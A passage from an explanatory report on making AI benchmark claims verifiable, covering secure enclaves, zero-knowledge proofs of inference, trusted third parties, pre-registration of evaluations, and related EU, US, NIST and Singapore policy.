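3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running, and checks it.
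4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each side can provide a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its code and secret files to the enclave. It may redact parts of the code.
6. Each side reads the rest of the other's code and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

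The sixth step is the hardest, because redacted code could copy the prompts and send them out. PySyft addresses this by letting redacted code call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. The code could then multiply two matrices but couldn't open a network connection, so an evaluator could safely approve it without reading it.

In AVERI's test, Gemini's responses left the enclave encrypted, and AVERI decrypted them. Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff graded the responses and gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes Carly Tryens's pilot report for AVERI and notes that nobody published a safety score.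 The pilot showed that the method works in practice, but it gave the public no performance claim to check.

### What it cost

Trask and colleagues estimate that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing required, although they took this figure from NVIDIA's earlier measurements, not from the pilot. They say the main obstacle was the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, but don't say how long it took. AVERI took no payment. It refuses money from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free API use from several, including Google DeepMind.

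Much of the difficulty comes from having real secrets to protect, as a 2024 rehearsal shows. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how OpenMined worked with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic to test an open model, GPT-2, on a five-row sample of a biology dataset. Neither the model nor the sample was valuable enough to need protection. Loading the files and running the test took just over a minute. In the test two years later, both sides had something they wanted to protect, though Google chose the cheapest model in a family more than a year old.

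Larger models also fit in enclaves. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 graphics processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service Pour Demain used. The enclave normally slowed the model by 5% to 7%, but by 33% to 38% when the evaluators recorded its internal activations.

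Encryption mainly slows the traffic between the main processor and the graphics processor. Normally the graphics processor replays a recorded sequence of operations after one instruction per token, so there is little traffic to slow. The recording tools Pour Demain used require the main processor to issue hundreds of instructions separately instead. In one set of timings, this made the model about 3.5 times slower even without an enclave, so most of the total slowdown came from the tools. An evaluator who needs only Model M's answers would avoid the slowdown they caused.

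### What the attestation proves

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The attestation contains all the hashes and a signature that can be checked against the manufacturer's certificate. The evaluator sends a fresh random number with its request so that nobody can answer with an old attestation, then compares the hashes with the ones it expects.

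A matching hash identifies the program but doesn't show what it does. The evaluator also needs the source code and a way of compiling it that gives exactly the same file every time. Without repeatable compilation, the evaluator can't tell whether the program in the enclave came from the code it read.

The pilot fell short of this in several ways. Gemini relied on some of Google's proprietary functions, which the team judged too hard to replace with open-source ones, so nobody could inspect all the code or restrict it to the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because compiling it requires private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

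These gaps matter more because, in the pilot, Google was both the machine's operator and the vendor that wasn't supposed to see the prompts. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the operator, and Trask and colleagues argue that the operator could break it only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. AVERI, however, had to trust Google's unreadable code and its verification service to keep the prompts from Google. It also had to trust Google not to tamper with the hardware, since NVIDIA's description of the H100's protection excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks", as quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Google had little reason to cheat on a small pilot, but when a test decides whether a vendor can sell a model, the evaluator should insist on a cloud that the vendor doesn't own.

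Enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), also fail through ordinary mistakes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in the enclaves Meta built to process WhatsApp messages with AI. Eight were serious enough that they might have let an attacker get around the privacy protections. Trail of Bits' first lesson is never to trust data that the attestation's hashes don't cover.

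Model weights can easily be such data, because the enclave loads them after it starts. The attestation ties a score to a particular weights file only if the approved program hashes the file and reports the hash with the score. Trask and colleagues don't describe this step in the pilot, but it would be easy to add. Without it, Model M's vendor could load a different model from the one it named, and the attestation would still be valid.

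Even with that hash, customers wouldn't know they were getting the same model. The vendor would have to run its public service in an enclave too and report the hash of the weights there, so customers could compare the two hashes. Some companies already sell attested services, mainly to keep customers' prompts private. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Andrew Miller (2026) names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, and reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. A customer's software can check the attestation before it sends a prompt, and public logs let an auditor check later what was running on a given day.

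Miller also gives a reason for caution. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone trying to use them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs only enclave-based services. One company is too small a sample to show that enclaves don't help, but an attested service isn't necessarily safe.

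The attestation would still be valid if 300 of the 1,000 questions run on Model M were faulty. A vendor might normally notice the faults and complain, but in the pilot Google couldn't read the prompts or the responses, so it couldn't challenge AVERI's grading. As with any hidden test, an evaluator would still need independent reviewers for its questions. The attestation also doesn't show how many other variants the vendor tested first.

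### Was it double-blind?

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) uses "double-blind" to mean that the evaluator couldn't see Gemini's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. The term has a different meaning in drug trials, where neither the patients nor the researchers who assess them know who received the drug, so their expectations can't influence the results.

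The pilot wasn't double-blind by the medical standard, because AVERI knew it was testing a Google model and its own staff graded the responses. A grader who expects Google's models to be safe might grade a borderline response too leniently, and one who is anxious to look independent might grade it too harshly. "Mutual secrecy", a term Trask and colleagues also use, is more accurate.

AVERI could have blinded the graders fairly easily by running the same prompts through a few open-weight models on its own computers, removing the models' names and mixing all the responses together. The graders might still have recognized Gemini's style, but they would have had to guess.

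### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such proofs for test scores. For Model M, the vendor would first publish a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It would then run the model on the questions and publish the answers, with a proof that the committed weights produced them. Anyone could check the proof and grade the answers.

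Such a proof is possible because a model's calculation consists of a huge number of simple steps, which the vendor turns into equations. The checker tests combinations of these equations at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The checker doesn't have to repeat the calculation or trust a chip manufacturer or a cloud company.

However, this protects only the vendor's secret. The vendor has to run the model to make the proof, so it sees the questions. South and colleagues designed their method for public inputs. If an evaluator sent its questions only after the vendor had committed to a model, it would know that the vendor hadn't trained that model on them, but it would need new questions for the next model.

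The other obstacle was the memory and time needed to produce proofs. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that EZKL, the tool several of South's co-authors work on, ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine once a transformer's internal width passed 512. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768. Later tools did better but were still slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proofs took an average of 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, with 32 processor threads and only 16 tokens of text. zkLLM, a 2024 system, could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured it on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and found that a proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check.

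Proofs are no longer computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, though *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still described them that way in April. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proved 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Making a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that has handled the largest model so far, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100.

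If Model M were the size of Qwen2.5-32B, its test would now be affordable to prove. Its 1,000 answers contain at most 8 million tokens, so at Solberg's rate the proofs would cost

(8,000,000 / 4,096) × $0.064 ≈ $125

and take one graphics processor about 50 hours. Longer answers cost slightly more per token.

But neither system, as Solberg describes it, could prove the test in the specimen registration while fully hiding the weights. The registered settings allow answers of up to 8,000 tokens and require random sampling at a temperature of 0.7. FlashProve hides the weights, but Anthropic measured it on passages of 1,024 tokens, and it doesn't check random sampling. By default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token. Solberg's system covers a whole answer, including the sampling, and works with up to 16,384 tokens. But each of its proofs reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000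 proofs would reveal them completely. The vendor would reach that number after twenty tests of 1,000 questions. Solberg therefore recommends the system for open-weight models.

Both systems also prove results about a slightly different model from the one a vendor would normally sell. The proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic instead of the rounded decimals that ordinary models use, so the vendor has to convert the model first. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Test scores changed much less. On two newer Qwen models, the converted versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K. A proved score applies only to the converted model, so the vendor would have to sell that version too or report both scores.

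Vendors could use the same commitment to reassure customers. A customer could demand proofs for one answer in a thousand, chosen at random after the answers arrive. Even if each proof took 50 times as much computing as running the model, this would add only about 5% to the vendor's computing. A vendor that switched models for most requests would soon fail to produce a proof.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that needs much less computation. The vendor commits to all the intermediate values in the calculation, then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4. But the check examines only part of the calculation, so it gives weaker assurance than a full proof, and it exposes some of the weights every time.

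### Choosing between an enclave, a proof and a third party

The simplest arrangement is for both sides to give their secrets to a body they both trust, as in the AITE programme run by NIST. This needs no new cryptography, and the body can inspect the questions, the answers and the model when something goes wrong. But a single break-in could expose both the test and the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) lists theft of the model among the dangers of remote evaluation.

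| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The chip manufacturers, the operator of the machine and whoever checked the code | Nobody, if the mathematics and the checking software are sound | The third party and its security |
| Who sees the questions | The evaluator | The evaluator and the vendor | The third party |
| Who sees the weights | The vendor | The vendor | The third party |
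| Extra computing | About 5% to 7% | 41 to 50 times the cost of running the model, in Solberg's system | Almost none |
| Largest language model reported | About 744 billion parameters | 400.7 billion parameters | Any model the third party can run |

An enclave suits Model M's hidden test best because it is the only arrangement that can keep the questions from the vendor and the weights from everybody else. It is the wrong choice for a test with public questions, because the evaluator would be paying lawyers and code reviewers only to protect the weights. Once somebody builds a proof system that hides the weights and covers long answers, a proof would protect the weights without lawyers or code reviewers. Customers could also check the proof themselves, even years after the vendor had retired the model.

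## Who requires these practices, and how far they are followed

A vendor has little reason to pay for an enclave, a proof or a reviewed plan unless a customer or a government asks for one. In Europe, some AI companies have promised to make their safety evaluations reproducible. Elsewhere, official bodies mostly give advice, and there is little sign that evaluators register plans publicly.

### The EU's code of practice

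The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models for systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet that duty. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to comply with the Act in some other way.

Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. An evaluation has internal validity if the result comes from what the evaluators meant to test rather than from, say, a bug in the harness. It has external validity if the result also holds outside the test.

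A company could meet the reproducibility requirement without registering anything, because a score picked from many attempts can still be reproducible. The requirement also covers only evaluations of serious risks, so it doesn't help a customer who wants to check Model M's 85% score in mathematics.

### Advice from NIST and the international network

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. The guide is voluntary and covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It seems to be unfinished, because the international network was still linking to the draft in July, and a list of NIST news that runs to late November includes no announcement of a final version. NIST has since issued another draft, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.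 Its comment period ends on February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

PRML's author notes on Manifund that AI 800-2 compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration. The comparison is fair, except that outsiders cannot check the date of a private file.

In comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton urged NIST to treat reliability as an objective separate from accuracy. One model might get the same 850 of 1,000 questions right every time, while another has an 85% chance of getting each question right. Both would score about 85%, but only the first model would fail predictably enough for a customer to learn which questions to avoid.

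The international network has ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. It published a first list of agreed practices in February, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). A fuller guide followed in July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul that the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it mostly leaves out agent tests and the interpretation of results.

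The guide's glossary calls pre-registration best practice and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before evaluators start setting up the model. But the main text says only that evaluators should decide in advance why they are testing and what they want to measure. An institute could meet the glossary's definition internally without leaving a dated record that an outsider could check.

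The guide's advice on keeping records is more useful. It asks evaluators to note every prompt and setting they tried, why they changed it and what happened to the score. It also asks them to keep the full logs and label each run as debugging, development or final test. A checker could use those logs to count the discarded prompts, but the guide does not ask evaluators to publish the logs.

The guide also recommends tuning on one set of questions and testing on another. It suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. The specimen registration for Model M nearly reversed this split, with 500 questions for development and 1,000 for the test. If the vendor kept only 300 of the 1,500 for the test, the standard error would rise from 1.1 points to 2.1. The pass mark for a claim of more than 85% would then be about 88.4%, and a model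 with a true accuracy of 88% would miss it more often than not. A footnote in the guide says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions usually matters more.

One of the guide's recommendations could introduce bias. It says that before the main run, evaluators should compare their results on two to five exploratory questions with the developer's published score and investigate any large difference. This can reveal that a hosting company is serving a damaged copy of the model. But even with five questions, a score of 85% has a standard error of 16 points. Evaluators who look for faults only when their results differ from the developer's will also tend to end up agreeing with the developer.

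### The US testing framework

In the US, an executive order signed on June 2, 2026 called for tests of how well advanced models can hack. The White House had completed the testing framework by early August, and taking part is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that officials use a classified benchmark, with a classified threshold, to decide which models the framework covers. Developers are then asked to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before selected partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it.

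The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for records on the Trump administration's AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

If the government decided that Model M was below the threshold, the public couldn't re-score the answers, re-run the test or write new questions of the same kind. If it later decided that Model N was above the threshold, nobody outside the government could tell whether Model N was better at hacking or officials had lowered the threshold.

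Keeping the questions secret makes sense because a realistic hacking test could help attackers, and vendors could train on it. But the government could still prove that it chose the threshold before each round of tests by publishing a salted hash of the benchmark and the threshold beforehand. An inspector with a security clearance could later confirm that neither had changed.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on vendors for money. They could give the government a second opinion from people able to catch technical mistakes. But these centres work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the vendors than of the agency whose standard they were assessing.

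Other US government testing is easier to check. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a centre that runs unclassified evaluations and makes voluntary agreements with developers. The centre has announced results for Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone with enough hardware can retest.

### What evaluators recommend

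Some evaluators want more than the official guides call for. According to PRML's author, a 2026 paper by 48 authors on auditing frontier AI companies recommends registering evaluation protocols before anyone knows the results. The UK's AI Security Institute says it uses such pre-registration in its own work. This should reduce selection inside the institute, but outsiders can confirm that a plan was pre-registered only if it has a public, dated record.

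In September 2026, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies to test developers' claims and report publicly on what they find. According to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies have already committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, but as the title suggests, access alone doesn't inform the public.

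An embedded evaluator could catch cheating that a timestamp can't reveal, such as registering a plan after a secret first run. With access to the vendor's logs, the evaluator might find that run, unless the vendor had deleted the record or used a computer the evaluator couldn't see. The evaluator could also count how many variants the vendor tested before choosing one.

But an evaluator who works inside a company for months may come to share its outlook. Like any outside evaluator, they need the right to publish. It would also help if the company couldn't choose the individual evaluator or end the arrangement early because of a bad report.

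### Two counts of how often evaluators do this

Reuel and colleagues found that 0.0% of the 635 benchmarks in the *Evaluation Cards* corpus had a link to a pre-registration. This figure measures how often a documentation field was filled in, so it doesn't prove that nobody registers AI evaluations. The field for whether a benchmark is still maintained was also filled in for 0.0% of them, though every benchmark is either maintained or not. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation complete.

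The form also records any link to a registered plan under the benchmark. If a team registers a plan to test a model on an existing benchmark, the benchmark's own page may never mention it, because the plan belongs to the team's evaluation. Some researchers do register their work, as Zhang did for a study of imaginary physics and Lu did for a study of compression. Reuel and colleagues also registered the literature review behind their form. So people who look up a benchmark in this database won't find a registered plan, but the count doesn't measure how many plans exist elsewhere.

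The other count comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which specialists test companies' AI applications. According to the OECD, each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report. The organizers ask participants, in writing, to publish their pass thresholds. Of the 29 case studies published from the 2025 and 2026 rounds, only three let a reader work out the rule for passing, and only one gave an explicit number.

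PRML's author made this count and has a commercial interest in a low result, which makes PRML look more necessary. The author's company, Falsify OÜ, registered in Estonia in August 2026, is seeking grants and has discussed paid pilots worth €3,000 to €7,500 each. But the author published a judgment for each of the 29 case studies, so a sceptic can check them all in an afternoon or two.

The only numerical threshold was 80%, a benchmark that auditors commonly use to check for bias in hiring. The author first wrote that a New York City law required this number, then corrected the claim to say that the law requires the audit and its disclosure but doesn't set the threshold.

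The testers may have agreed on thresholds with the client beforehand and left them out of the case study, so the missing rules don't show that the thresholds were chosen late. Stating a clear rule in the final report, as three case studies do, doesn't make an evaluation registered. The sandbox also tests applications instead of the underlying models, so the count is weak evidence of how vendors report benchmark scores.

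### What a vendor loses by committing first

A vendor that registers its evaluation in advance can't choose a flattering result afterward, and it may have to publish a failure. Model M could miss the pass mark in the specimen registration through bad luck, even if its true accuracy is 88%. Without a registration, the vendor could announce whatever score it got.

Model M's rivals might not register their evaluations either. Suppose a rival has ten variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 86%, tests each on 500 questions and publishes the best score. If the errors were independent, that score would average about 88.4%. The rival's model would look slightly better than Model M, though its true accuracy is two points lower.

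Customers could change this by treating an unregistered score as a bad sign. Imagine five vendors whose models have true accuracies of 90%, 88%, 86%, 84% and 82%. Customers can't tell the models apart, so they assume that any unregistered model is average:

1. At first the average is 86%. The vendors at 90% and 88% gain by registering, because customers will then learn that their models are better than average.
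2. The average of the other three is now 84%, so the vendor at 86% gains by registering too.
3. The average of the last two is 83%, so the vendor at 84% registers, and customers can work out that the remaining model is the worst.

This works only if customers notice when a registration is missing and registering puts little burden on vendors. If the delay, the work and the risk of a public failure are as bad for a vendor as losing 3.5 points of perceived accuracy, only the vendor at 90% will register. The vendor at 88% would gain at most 3 points, so it would not register, and neither would the others.

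Keeping the burden low is therefore important. A short form for routine tests would help, and so would reporting a near miss as a score with its margin of error, instead of only as a failure. The vendor would still have to state that the model missed the pass mark, but customers could see that 86.5% was much closer to it than 70%.

### Who could insist

Several groups have something a vendor wants, and could ask for a registered evaluation in return:

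| Who | What they could demand | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | A dated plan, the result on each item and permission to test the model on their own tasks | Small customers have little bargaining power |
| Regulators | Registration of every test that a vendor uses to show a model is safe, with a deadline for the results | They need legal authority and staff who can read the plans |
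| Journals | A registered plan and the replication materials before they publish a paper | Vendors can announce scores without a journal |
| Insurers | A registered score, or a higher premium without one | They may rely less on test scores once they have data on claims |

Large customers can probably act soonest, because they don't need a new law. NIST's centre already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for US agencies, to support AI evaluation in federal purchasing. The agencies could ask bidders for a registered test. If they also published the plans and results, smaller customers would benefit without having to negotiate.

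In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish new clinical trials that hadn't been registered before enrolling patients. Drug companies wanted to publish in those journals, so the rule gave them a strong reason to register their trials. AI journals could set a similar rule for academic studies of models, but it would have little effect on the scores in a vendor's launch announcement.

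An insurer has a financial reason to care about inflated scores, because trusting one would lead it to charge too little. Suppose a company uses Model M for 10,000 tasks a year, and each mistake costs $50. At the advertised accuracy of 85%, the expected loss is $75,000 a year. If selection had raised the score by 2.75 points, the true accuracy would be 82.25% and the expected loss $88,750, or 18% more. The company's tasks may also differ from the test questions, so the insurer should ask for a trial on a sample of those tasks as well.

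### Registration as a box to tick

A rule may achieve very little if nobody enforces it. Singapore's organizers asked for thresholds in writing, but most of the case studies lacked them. Similarly, most of the early psychology studies that earned a pre-registration badge had undisclosed deviations from their registered plans.

Vendors could also comply only on paper, by registering a test that every recent model passes or a plan so vague that almost any prompt and scoring rule would fit it. They could still truthfully tell customers that they had registered their evaluation. Long forms can make this worse, because people filling in dozens of fields may copy the last set of answers. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted forms that must be filled in by hand, so their own system collects as much as it can automatically. It also doesn't give grades, which removes one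 reason to fill in fields just to look good.

A customer or regulator can compare a few registered plans with the final reports, which makes it riskier for a vendor to register a plan and then not follow it. If a vendor makes 20 registered claims in a year and 5 of them hide a deviation, checking 4 at random has about a 72% chance of catching at least one. This works only if the plans are specific enough for a deviation to show. A plan that names no prompt, scoring rule or pass mark should go back to the vendor before the test begins.
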